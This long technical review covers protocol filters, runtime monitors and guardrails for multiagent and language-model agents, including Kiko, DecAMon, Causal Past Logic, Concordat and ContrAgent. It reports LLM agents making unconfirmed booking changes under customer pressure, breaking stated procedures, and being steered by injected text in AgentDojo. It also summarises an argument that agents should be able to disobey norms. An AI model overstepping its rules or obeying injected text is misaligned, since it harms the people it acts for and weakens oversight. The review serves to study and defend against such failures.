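Kiko's filter is easy to bypass on purpose. Its decision makers are Python functions that run alongside the adapter, and the agent's configuration lists the other agents' network addresses, so a decision maker could open its own connection and send Sally a packet directly. The filter protects a principal from mistakes in its own agent's code, but it does not protect other agents from a principal who wants to cheat.

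Incoming messages must also go through the filter, because it checks later messages against the history. Suppose Sally gives Bob a price by telephone. Bob's filter has no record of it, so it blocks a Buy at that price, which is inconvenient but safe. But if Sally rescinds a quote by telephone, Bob's filter has no record of that either and lets him buy. A missing message can make the filter too strict or too lenient, depending on whether the protocol requires its information to be present or absent before a later message is sent.

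A third party can make its filters harder to bypass if everyone refuses messages that have not passed through them. A bank that accepted instructions only from an approved governor would not have accepted Bob's. The rule protects only those who apply it, so Bob could still send incorrect messages to other banks that did not.

### Actions outside the protocol

Even a filter that nobody can bypass checks only messages. Sally could send a shipment notice without shipping anything, and the bank could report a transfer it never made. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) similarly argues that current standards for AI agents, including A2A, check whether a message is well formed but not whether the agent may carry out the action it proposes, such as issuing a refund or deleting a database. Fatmi, whose company develops a separate component to authorise such actions, argues that this component must also be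 impossible to bypass.

The objection is weaker for actions that consist of sending a message. When Sally sends a quote, she sets the price, and when Bob sends a Buy, he accepts it, so there is no further action for another component to check. A shipment notice, however, only reports that a bat has been shipped. The seller's principal could have the warehouse release goods only after the filter has approved the notice. That would prevent an unauthorised shipment, but the filter could still approve a notice for an empty box.

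### Why a principal would install a filter

Bob's principal has its own reasons to install a filter. A bug that makes Bob buy the wrong item costs the principal money, and a message that contradicts Sally's history has no effect if her filter discards it. Kiko's adapter also saves programming work, so a programmer may choose it for convenience and get the check as well.

None of this deters a principal who expects to profit from breaking the rules. If Sally's agent shipped the bat after any Transfer, whatever the amount, Bob could get it for 3 instead of 5. Sally can remove this incentive by checking incoming messages herself. She can't make Bob install a filter, but hers reduces what he can gain by not having one.

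Operators of shared systems have their own reasons to filter messages. A cloud provider that drops invalid messages early saves capacity and protects its other customers' programs from crashing, and a marketplace can admit only agents that use its filter. If no operator can require a filter, a principal who could profit from cheating may comply only if the other agents can prove a violation and penalise it afterwards.

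## Checking messages after they are sent

A penalty works only if somebody detects the violation, and a filter can't check the messages of an agent whose principal never installed one. Other parties can instead observe the agent's messages after it sends them. Anyone with access to the agent's program can also examine the program before it runs.

### Checking an agent before it runs

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, in *Protocol Conformance for Logic-based Agents*, define three levels of conformance. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the row above:

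| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The agent never sends an illegal message | Bob may ignore Sally's quote |
| Exhaustive | It also sends at least one legal reply to every legal message | Bob must buy or reject |
| Robust | It also answers every illegal message with a special reply, such as "not understood" | Bob must object to a quote he never asked for |

A protocol filter guarantees weak conformance, but an agent that never sends anything is also weakly conformant to any protocol. Whether silence is acceptable depends on the setting. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, so silence means "no". In some debate protocols, silence counts as consent, so an agent that fails to reply may commit itself by accident.

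Endriss and colleagues study agents that choose their replies with if-then rules. In this form, the sample buyer from the Kiko paper has two rules:

- If a Quote arrives and the price is below 20, send Buy.
- If a Quote arrives and the price is 20 or more, send Reject.

To check the agent, they delete its private conditions, here the price limits, and merge the rules that respond to the same message. This gives the agent's response space: "If a Quote arrives, send Buy or Reject." If the protocol follows logically from the response space, the agent is weakly conformant. Bob passes because the protocol allows the same two replies. His principal could show the response space to Sally's principal without revealing the limit of 20, but Sally's principal would have to trust that it matched Bob's program.

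An agent can fail the test even if it would never break the protocol, because a private condition may prevent it from ever using an illegal reply. Exhaustive conformance is harder to establish because it depends on these conditions. In *Logic-based Agent Communication Protocols*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues check whether the conditions cover every case for each message the agent should expect. For example, if Bob has one reply for prices below 20 and another for all other prices, he always answers. No algorithm can settle this question for all possible rules, but the researchers expect typical rules to be simple enough to check.

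These tests apply to protocols in which two agents take turns and the latest message determines the legal replies. Even for these protocols, deleting the conditions from an agent's rules can hide a bug. A faulty Bob who answers every quote with both a Buy and a Reject has the same response space as a Bob who correctly chooses between them. Endriss and colleagues note that rules with overlapping conditions can produce two replies at once, which their protocols forbid. A checker would therefore also have to show that the conditions never overlap.

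An agent that fails the test can add the protocol's rules to its own knowledge base. Its reasoning procedure then rules out any reply that contradicts them, as a protocol filter would. Unlike a filter, the added rules can also cause the agent to send a reply. If the protocol allows only one reply to a message, an agent with no rule of its own for that message may now send that reply instead of staying silent.

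### Monitors that follow a trace expression

In runtime verification, a monitor compares the messages of a running system with a formal specification and reports any violation. The monitor needs no access to the agent's program. On agent platforms such as JADE and Jason, it can get the messages from a sniffer, a component that observes the communication layer without disturbing the agents.

Trace expressions, the notation behind Trace-F, can serve as the specification. For one enactment of Purchase, the expression is

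RFQ : Quote : (Buy ∨ Reject)

The colon means "followed by", and ∨ means that one alternative excludes the other. The monitor keeps an expression for what may still happen and rewrites it after each message:

| Message observed | Expression afterwards |
|---|---|
| RFQ | Quote : (Buy ∨ Reject) |
| Quote | Buy ∨ Reject |
| Buy | empty |
| Reject | none, so the monitor reports a violation |

A message is valid if some rewriting rule applies to it in the current state. A separate test determines whether the run may end at that point. The run may not end after the Quote, but this monitor, like those built from session types, cannot distinguish a late answer from a missing one.

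For Purchase, this works much like the state machines built from session types. Trace expressions can also describe protocols that need counting, such as any number of orders followed by the same number of deliveries and then the same number of payments. Linear temporal logic is a standard language for monitors. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi show in *Comparing trace expressions and linear temporal logic for runtime verification* that trace expressions can express everything it can express at run time, and more. *RV4JaCa* (2022) brings runtime verification of agent protocols to JaCaMo, another agent platform. One of its specifications requires an agent to reply before it sends messages about something else.

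### Dividing the work among monitors

A single monitor for a large system can become a bottleneck, but giving each agent its own monitor can let violations through. *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) gives the example of two students running experiments for a paper. If the results are good, the first student asks their supervisor to meet. If not, the second student asks a colleague to meet. If both students send their messages, they break the protocol, but each message would pass a monitor that covers only its sender or its receiver.

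DecAMon is an algorithm that works out which agents must share a monitor. It searches the trace expression for critical points, which are pairs of messages that have no agent in common and that the protocol either treats as alternatives or requires to occur one directly after the other. For each critical point, an agent from one message must share a monitor with an agent from the other. The students' protocol has one critical point, which can be handled in four ways, such as monitoring the two students together. Ferrando and colleagues prove that the resulting monitors detect a violation at a critical point exactly when a central monitor would.

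Purchase has no critical points, because every message involves both Bob and Sally. A monitor for either of them could detect a Reject after a Buy. This changes if the specification treats sending and receiving as separate events, because only Bob takes part in sending the Buy and only Sally in receiving it. DecAMon would then put Bob and Sally under one monitor, since a monitor for Sally alone cannot check that Bob sent what she received. Assumptions about the network can make some of these groupings unnecessary.

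Ferrando and colleagues tested DecAMon on 11 protocols. For eight of them, it found every safe grouping within 14 milliseconds. The hardest protocol had 15 agents and 5,632 safe groupings, which took about two minutes to list, but a version that finds one grouping at a time produced its first in 9 milliseconds. The experiments measured only the time needed to plan the monitors, not how quickly the monitors detect violations or whether they slow the agents down. DecAMon assumes that the monitors can observe every event, and Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2022) address systems where they cannot.

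### Causal Past Logic

A monitor for several agents must collect information from different places, and some may arrive late. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) deals with this by making each verdict depend only on information that could have reached the agent concerned.

In the main example, language-model agents review a software patch. A TestRunner tests it, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the tests have passed, the scan has cleared the patch, and both results concern the version it is about to merge. It must also know of no later failure. The condition on the tests is

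@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The symbol @ selects the latest TestRunner event causally visible to the Committer, meaning that a chain of messages leads from that event to the Committer. S stands for "since". The formula requires that, as far as the Committer can know, the tests passed at some point and no failure or new round of testing has followed.

To evaluate such formulas, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts how many events of every agent are visible to it. It also stores the truth value of each formula at the latest visible event of each agent, along with any variables the formulas need. Every message carries a copy of these records. The receiver copies only the entries for agents whose count is higher in the message than in its own records, so an old message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information. Bollig proved that the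 computed value always matches the formula's definition and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

Suppose the TestRunner reports a pass and then a failure, but the failure report is still in transit when the Committer decides. The condition holds, and the Committer may merge the faulty patch. A central log ordered by sending time would show the failure, but the Committer has no access to one. Bob is in the same position when he buys while Sally's Rescind is in transit.

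Causal Past Logic evaluates past events, but it is not purely an after-the-fact check, because the result can stop the Committer from merging or make it ask a human. Unlike a protocol filter, it can also use the internal state of other agents, such as the TestRunner's status, as long as every agent runs the framework and reports its state honestly.

In Bollig's measurements, the code-review condition took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. A different condition with 32 agents added 17 kilobytes. In the most demanding test, with eight agents, 128 conditions and 128 variables, each message carried 58 kilobytes and took about 3 milliseconds to process. These times exclude encoding and transmission.

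Bollig also had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, write two workflows with such conditions, three times each. All six final versions worked. In one run, Codex first placed "since" so that it applied to the deciding agent's history instead of the remote agent's, but its own tests exposed the mistake.

### A Reject after a Buy

Suppose Bob has sent a Buy for the bat at 5, and a bug then makes his reasoner request a Reject under the same ID. The table compares a filter in Bob's agent with a monitor that observes his messages but cannot block them:

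| | Filter | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the Reject | It never leaves Bob's agent | It goes to Sally |
| Who learns of the violation | Bob's reasoner, if the filter reports it | The monitor's operator, and anyone the operator tells |
| When | Before sending | After the monitor observes the Reject |
| What Sally may have done by then | Acted on a valid purchase | Shipped the bat, or sold it to somebody else |
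| What somebody has to undo | Nothing | Possibly a shipment or a sale |

In the monitored case, Sally's record depends on which message arrives first. If the Buy arrives first, she may ship the bat at once. A Kiko filter on her side then discards the Reject because the Reject's value for `done` contradicts the Buy's, so the sale stands and the violation does little harm.

If the Reject arrives first, Sally records it, and her filter discards the Buy. She may then sell the bat to another customer while Bob waits for his delivery. If Bob used the same value for `done` in both messages, a filter that discards only messages with contradictory values would record both a purchase and a rejection.

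A monitor can also report the wrong message when messages arrive out of order. If Bob sends the Buy before the Reject but the Reject reaches Sally first, a monitor that observes messages as they reach Sally accepts the Reject and reports the Buy as the violation. A monitor next to Bob would report the Reject. Both detect a violation, but identifying the message that broke the rule requires knowing the order in which Bob sent them. A vector clock could preserve that order, but Bob's own agent would have to maintain it.

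A report from the monitor does not restore the earlier state. Bindings in BSPL are permanent, and Purchase has no message for cancelling a sale. The principals would have to arrange a return or compensation some other way.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | Protocol filter | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One agent's history | The messages of all the agents it covers |
| Delay to each message | The time the check takes | None, if it works on copies |
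| Mistake about a correct message | The message does not go out | A false accusation |
| Mistake about an incorrect message | The message goes out | The violation goes unreported |
| Sender's cooperation | Needed, unless a third party runs the filter | Not needed, if the operator can read the messages |
| Missed duty | Not detected | Detected once a deadline passes |

When Bob accepted an offer of 5 but told the bank to pay 3, neither the bank's filter nor Sally's could trace the error to him. A monitor that covered his messages to both could have compared the two prices and identified his instruction as the source. However, the monitor's operator would also learn about Bob's dealings with each of them.

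The harm from a mistake depends on what the message does. If a filter wrongly blocks a Buy, Bob may lose a good price. If a monitor wrongly reports it as a violation, the purchase still goes ahead, and Bob can dispute the report. But when a message triggers an irreversible payment, checking it first is favoured because missing a violation may do far more harm than a short delay.

A filter checks a message only when the reasoner requests to send it, so it cannot detect that Bob has failed to pay. A monitor with a clock can report him when his three days to pay run out, as the meaning computer does from an agent's own history. If the monitor is next to Bob, it can also establish that he never sent the payment, which Sally cannot do because the message might have been lost.

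A monitor may never reach a verdict on a rule that has no deadline. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a rule that some condition must keep recurring forever. No finite run can satisfy or violate this rule, so the monitor always outputs "?". For the rule "Bob eventually pays", a monitor can report that Bob has complied once he pays, but it can never report that he has broken the rule.

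### Should agents be able to break the rules?

The choice between blocking and monitoring depends on speed and cost, but also on whether agents should be able to break the rules at all. Researchers who study normative multiagent systems, in which social rules called norms govern the agents, disagree about this. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) uses Jones and Sergot's distinction between regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and regulation, which leaves them possible but gives agents reasons to comply, such as the threat of a sanction. A protocol filter is a form of regimentation of an agent's messages.

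Regimentation works only for actions that a computer system controls. Noriega and colleagues point out that a bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Software also cannot make a seller ship goods that a buyer has paid for. Commerce therefore also needs contracts, and usually somebody to enforce them.

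The best argument for regimentation, where it is possible, is that it prevents violations, so there is no victim to compensate, and that it works even on agents that do not fear punishment. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a driverless car that always speeds and whose owner wants everyone to know that fines are no obstacle to the rich. A speed limiter would stop this owner, although fines will not. Regimentation would likewise work on an agent whose principal is anonymous or bankrupt.

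Slavkovik and colleagues nevertheless argue that agents should be able to disobey, mainly because nobody can write rules that fit every situation, except in small, controlled settings. In one of their examples, a driverless taxi breaks the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. In another, a robot guide dog refuses to cross on a green light because a car is running the red light. Making these violations impossible could cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent.

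Violations can also show that a rule needs to change. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of activists who post images of breasts on a platform that bans them, because the ban also removes videos about checking for breast cancer. They propose that institutions treat four kinds of deliberate violation differently:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds to save time and hopes nobody notices | Sanction it, and review the monitoring |
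| Justified exception | A taxi speeds in a medical emergency | Record the violation, but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists break a rule openly and accept the penalty | Sanction them, and consider changing the rule |
| Trolling | A car's owner breaks the speed limit to show contempt for it | Sanction it, and ignore it when reviewing the rule |

The institution first determines whether a violation occurred, then classifies it and chooses a response. It checks the agent's stated reasons against the evidence, so the agent cannot escape a fine just by claiming an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and they assume that the institution makes no mistakes. They leave the design of an appeals procedure for future work.

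Their argument applies to some protocol rules better than others. Breaking the speed limit still gets the passenger to hospital, but breaking the rules of Purchase by sending a Reject after a Buy does not cancel the purchase, because the protocol gives the message no such effect. If Bob learns that the bat is dangerous, he needs a protocol with a cancellation message, which Purchase lacks.

By contrast, the rule in the longer purchase protocol that Bob may pay only after delivery can hurt both sides. Suppose Bob urgently needs a medicine that Sally cannot afford to ship until he pays. An early payment would help both of them, but Bob's filter would block it. Endriss and colleagues mention a more flexible approach by Yolum and Singh, in which agents may skip steps as long as the interaction still makes sense. Deciding whether it does requires an account of what the messages mean, not just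 the conditions for sending them.

### Using both

Many systems combine the two approaches. Noriega and colleagues describe online marketplaces such as eBay as mostly fixed workflows, plus some rules that users can break and the operator must then enforce. They attribute the balance to practical concerns such as efficiency, ease of use, risk and liability.

In a purchase, a filter could block a second answer to a quote, since sending one helps nobody. A monitor could track delivery and payment deadlines, which blocking messages cannot enforce, and watch for violations by agents without filters. The marketplace could then decide whether to penalize a late payment or excuse it.

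A filter also produces evidence for a later audit, because it records each message before sending it. An auditor could compare Bob's record with Sally's. If a Buy appears only in Bob's record, the network may have lost the message or Sally's filter may have discarded it. A message from Bob that appears only in Sally's record is more serious, because it means that he bypassed his filter, somebody forged the message, or one of them altered a record. Digital signatures would help the auditor rule out a forgery.

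## Filters around agents driven by language models

A Kiko reasoner is a Python function that fills in a form, so its output already has the structure the protocol requires. A language model produces text, which another component has to turn into a message with a type, a sender and receiver, an enactment and a value for each parameter before a filter can check it.

Most agent software has the model write a tool call instead of free text. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, explain that the model outputs a snippet in a fixed format, usually JSON, and the surrounding program then runs the tool with the parameters in the snippet. A programmer could offer each message in Purchase as a tool. Bob's model might then answer Sally's quote with:

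```
{"name": "Buy",
 "arguments": {"ID": 1, "item": "bat", "price": 5, "done": "accepted"}}
```

### From a tool call to a Buy message

In the notation that Christie and colleagues use for Kiko, this call has to become

`Bob -> Sally: Buy[5feceb66, 1, bat, 5, accepted]`

The first value identifies the multiagent system. The model did not supply it, or the names of the two agents, so the program has to take them from Bob's configuration. Each part of the message can go wrong in its own way:

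| Part | Source | Possible error | Does the filter catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | The model's choice of tool | Bob's principal wanted to reject the offer | No, the protocol allows both |
| System, sender and receiver | Bob's configuration | The program picks the system for another seller | Yes, unless that seller has made a matching quote |
| ID | The model | The model picks another open quote | Only if the item or price then disagrees |
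| Item and price | The model | The model alters or invents a value | Yes |
| `done` | The model | The value contains something it should not | No |

Free text can also express something the protocol has no message for. If Bob's model writes "I'll take it if you can do 4", it is making a counter-offer, which Purchase doesn't include. A translator that has to choose one of the four messages might choose Buy and commit Bob to paying 5, so it needs the option of reporting that no message fits.

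Developers often use constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating output that does not fit a given schema. This constrains the format but does not ensure that the content is correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested tool calls from several models and found no measured improvement in accuracy (0.0 percentage points) from adding a schema where the format was already valid. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) examined agents that take orders, a task close to Bob's. With a schema, the strongest model tested, GPT-OSS 120B, always produced valid output but got only 81.3% of orders right. Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, also always produced valid output, but it got 2.0% of orders right and 41.7% were accepted unsafely.

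Larger models also make errors, and not only in ordering. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that even models with more than 97% schema compliance got 17–31% of individual values wrong. Asking the model again does not necessarily help, because the program has no error to report. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) notes that retries repair invalid JSON but not a wrong answer in valid JSON.

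A protocol filter catches some of these errors by comparing values with the history, and enabled forms prevent others. If the adapter fills in the ID, item and price, the model only has to pick a form and supply `done`. In *Strabo*, Christie and colleagues mention that a language model could in principle choose among enabled actions in this way.

Forms can also hide a mistake. Suppose Sally has quoted 5 for a bat under ID 1 and 5 for a ball under ID 2, and Bob's model tries to buy the bat but picks ID 2. If the model wrote the whole message, "bat" would contradict the history and the filter would refuse it. But if the model only picked a form, the adapter would fill in "ball" and Bob would buy the ball. A programmer could use forms and still catch this mistake by having the model also name the item it is trying to buy and comparing that name with the form.

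Kiko also treats a decision as a single step, but a language model may take many seconds to answer. If Bob's adapter waits for the model, Sally's Rescind goes unprocessed, and if it doesn't wait, the Rescind may invalidate the Buy that the model is writing. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a guard that prompts a model for a typed action, checks it against the protocol state and other conditions, and either accepts it or returns a diagnostic. The guard has to process such operations one at a time or check the action again whenever the state has changed. For Bob, the second option means running Kiko's full send-check after the model answers.

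### Modelling Google's checkout standard

The rules in industrial standards for these agents are rarely in a form that a filter could use. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), for example, a standard for online shopping led by Google, consists of JSON schemas, prose explanations and example web requests. In its checkout, a Platform acts for the shopper and a Business sells the goods. The Platform can create, read, update, complete or cancel a checkout, and the Business replies to each request with the checkout's current contents.

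In *Strabo*, Christie and colleagues rewrite this checkout as a protocol in Langshaw. Its main line, with most attributes left out, is:

```
Platform: Create(cid, line_items, buyer, ...)
Business: Created(cid, Create, id, totals, ...)
Platform: Complete(cid, Created, id, payment_data, ...)
Business: Completed(cid, Complete, order)
```

An action that lists another action's name can happen only after that other action, so the Platform cannot complete a checkout before the Business confirms it. Other clauses give the Business sole authority over the totals and the order, and prevent a checkout from both completing and failing.

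Writing the protocol forced Christie and colleagues to settle several points that UCP leaves implicit or treats loosely:

| In UCP | In the Langshaw protocol |
|---|---|
| A create request has no identifier until the Business replies | Every action has a key, `cid`, from the start |
| Some fields are simple and others contain lists or records | The protocol treats every field as one value |
| Some fields are optional | The Platform sends an explicit empty value |
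| An update can overwrite earlier information | The Platform cancels the checkout and creates a new one |
| Each request has a reply | Each reply names the action it answers |
| The Platform waits for a reply before its next request | Completion requires the earlier confirmation |

The last point matters most for a filter. Suppose the Platform updates an order and completes it without waiting for a reply. If the network delays the update, the Business may complete the old version, and the shopper gets the wrong goods. UCP's schemas do not rule this out. In the Langshaw version, each revision has its own `cid`, so it is always clear which one the Platform is completing. However, a cancellation no longer shows whether the shopper has decided not to buy or has only changed the order.

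The simple Langshaw translation also drops the status that UCP's *Checkout Capability* specification gives each checkout. The Business sets this status to show whether the checkout is incomplete, needs the buyer to step in, or is ready to complete. The sequence of actions is supposed to imply the status, but the same actions are permitted after Created in all three cases. Unless the Business reports an unready checkout as failed, an adapter would let the Platform try to complete it too early. A longer version of the protocol has a separate action for changes of status.

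The protocol also lets the Platform send both Complete and Cancel for the same checkout. A server that holds the shared state then either accepts whichever arrives first or passes both to the Business. Accepting the first to arrive is the kind of arbitrary choice that Singh and colleagues criticised when they introduced Langshaw.

To test the protocol, Christie and colleagues connected their own Platform agent to Google's sample Business server through a proxy that translated each Langshaw action into web requests and each reply back into an action. The agent completed checkouts with the server. The agent took 97 lines of code and the proxy took 163, compared with 915 for Google's sample client, although these counts leave out the Peach library that does the protocol checking. Christie and colleagues present the test as evidence of feasibility, not of full conformance. An ordinary program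 made the Platform's decisions, so the test doesn't show how a language model would behave behind the adapter.

### Withholding tools until they are allowed

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library of the same name that checks a model's messages against a protocol, and measures the result. The paper starts from the rule that an airline's agent must describe a change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Developers usually put such a rule in the model's instructions and hope that the model follows it.

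In Concordat, the developer writes the agent as a class and marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state that follows. A refund agent, for instance, verifies the customer's identity, proposes a refund, and then waits for a human to approve it. The library uses these marks to build a finite-state protocol in the style of session types. It rejects the class if some state can never lead to an outcome. It also rejects a subclass that could bypass the original protocol, such as one that adds an instant refund.

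On each turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. If the model calls another tool anyway, the library returns an error before the tool runs. This works like Kiko's enabled forms, except that the model still writes the arguments. In the first live run, once a tool was no longer offered, the model stopped relying on a result it had already obtained from it. Sikaroudi then revised the instructions to say that tools appear step by step.

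The evaluation used the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, in which a second model plays the customer. The protocol had two states. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" unlocked the tools that change bookings, and any other customer message locked them again. The baseline was the benchmark's own agent, which had the same written policy but could use every tool at all times. To test the rule, Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to refuse the first request for confirmation with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if asked again.

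| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the gate and the measurement use the same test for a "yes". The standard agent's violations are more informative. Sikaroudi read what the customer said before 49 of those changes to confirm that it was not consent, and found only two doubtful cases. With cooperative customers, Haiku never broke the rule under either arrangement, and each agent passed 44 of 50 tasks.

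Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant, but the Haiku runs suggest how Concordat might reduce the number of tasks passed. In 13 runs only the standard agent passed, and in 11 of these the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then told the agent to restate the change and ask again instead. In the gpt-4.1 runs, which came after this revision, the Concordat agent made 7 transfers and the standard agent made 11. Because the model also changed, these results do not isolate the effect of the new instructions. With Concordat, running Haiku cost slightly less and running gpt-4.1, whose conversations became longer, cost about 11% more.

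The two-state protocol is also weaker than the airline's rule. Sikaroudi points out that it would accept "yes, but not that one". The protocol also doesn't connect the "yes" to a particular change, so the agent could describe one change and make another, or make several, before the customer's next message. In BSPL, a designer could make the proposed change a parameter that the confirmation and the booking must both repeat. The filter would then refuse a booking that differed from what the customer confirmed.

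### Contracts over a sequence of tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each proposed tool call against rules about the whole sequence of calls. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that every refund stays within the authorised amount. If the service fails, ContrAgent can report that the problem came from the environment instead of the agent.

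The contracts use a temporal logic for finite sequences. The rule that a refund requires an earlier policy check is

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

Here U means "until" and G means "always", so either no refund occurs before the check, or no refund occurs at all. The logic's basic statements are tests that a program can evaluate without a language model, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an amount is below a limit. Each contract corresponds to a finite automaton, much as a session type corresponds to a state machine. A language model helps write the contracts and people review them, but the checking uses no model.

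When ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the call from its record, as a protocol filter leaves the history unchanged when it blocks a message. It then sends the model a message that names the contract involved and, where possible, the next step, for example "call check_policy first". Neither Kiko nor Peach reports this much. If a contract requires an action, ContrAgent sends the model a reminder and may block other calls until the model performs the action, but it cannot force the model to perform it.

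Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Each task comes with a procedure that either permits or forbids the customer's request. They ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that it did not carry out.

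| Set-up | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The agent in the first row did not know the rules, so its low safety is unsurprising. The second row is a better baseline, and ContrAgent's main advantage over it is blocking far fewer legitimate requests. Enforcement keeps a weak model within the rules without making it more capable. With a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45% while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, but ContrAgent's success fell to 68%.

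Results were weaker when Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. The contracts rarely flagged a safe run but caught only about 75% of the unsafe ones. They caught 54.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover, so a perfect checker would have missed those runs too.

ContrAgent was also tested on replayed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text hidden in an email or search result tries to make an agent do something harmful. It blocked calls that sent something to a recipient who appeared only in such untrusted text. For GPT-4o, this would have cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, while lowering the share of ordinary tasks completed only from 72.6% to 71.8%. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds. However, the contracts' list of legitimate recipients came partly from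 the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed system would not have. A replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Two of the paper's authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of Sponsio's software.

### Single actions and whole workflows

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a simpler alternative for developers who mainly want to stop dangerous actions. Users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

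On a set of risky programming tasks, the rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe executions. In a simulated household, they prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop, but the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run of the agent. Asking a person takes longer and was sometimes unnecessary. The researchers inspected 24 flagged programs of one type and found them all harmless.

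AgentSpec's example rules judge one action in its current situation, so they can miss a violation that arises only from a combination of acceptable steps. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo and sends the aircraft across. No single step breaks a rule, but together the steps amount to misuse of the medical emblem. A BSPL filter can detect conflicts between steps if the protocol represents the relevant facts as parameters.

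Another approach is to generate the agents' programs so that they coordinate correctly from the start. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a system that takes one workflow written by a developer and derives a separate program for each agent. A message sequence chart shows each agent as a line and each message as an arrow between lines. One agent owns each choice and tells the other agents involved which branch to follow, so the nonlocal choices that Scribble and Trace-C cannot handle do not arise. The researchers proved that these programs cannot deadlock and checked the proof in Lean. They treat a call to a language model as a step with an unpredictable result.

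The proof does not cover whether the workflow does what it is supposed to do. In one experiment, models had to write workflows that divided a calculation among three calculators. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten cases, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied an instruction about division by zero. ZipperGen also assumes that one developer generates every agent's program, as in a company's internal system. Sally's principal would have no reason to run a program that Bob's principal had generated.

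### Safety and usefulness

The experiments provide evidence that models break rules that are stated to them but not enforced, at least under pressure, and that an outside check prevents the violations its rules describe. The experiments do not establish how often the strongest current models would break such rules. Sikaroudi ran Claude Opus 5.5 on only 20 airline tasks, with cooperative customers, and it made no unconfirmed changes.

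Ordinary benchmarks can miss these violations because they score only the outcome. Haiku made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks in its first run under pressure, but still received full marks in 8 of them because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem in recorded runs on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. Between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. This violation is minor, but even ignoring it, the model succeeded in all four attempts with no other violation on only 19% to 59% of tasks, depending on the domain.

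The checks take little time and need not reduce the number of completed tasks by much. Their advantage over written instructions seems to grow with the number of rules. On SOPBench, putting the procedure in the prompt gave 87% success on permitted tasks with one or two constraints but 18% on those with ten or more, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above for any number of constraints. The transfers in Concordat's first runs suggest that what the agent does after a refusal affects usefulness more than the time spent checking.

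All of these measurements concern one agent using tools, usually for a single organisation, so they are indirect evidence about Bob and Sally, whose agents act for different principals and exchange messages that may cross in transit or get lost. A direct test would put language models behind Kiko or Peach adapters on both sides and measure completed purchases as well as refused messages.

### What a permitted message can contain

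A filter does not check whether the price in a Quote is right. If Sally's model misreads a price list and quotes 5 for a bat that costs 50, the filter sends the quote. It then makes the mistake harder to correct, because every later message under that ID has to repeat that price. To correct it, Sally would need a protocol that lets her rescind the quote, and she would have to notice the error before Bob bought the bat.

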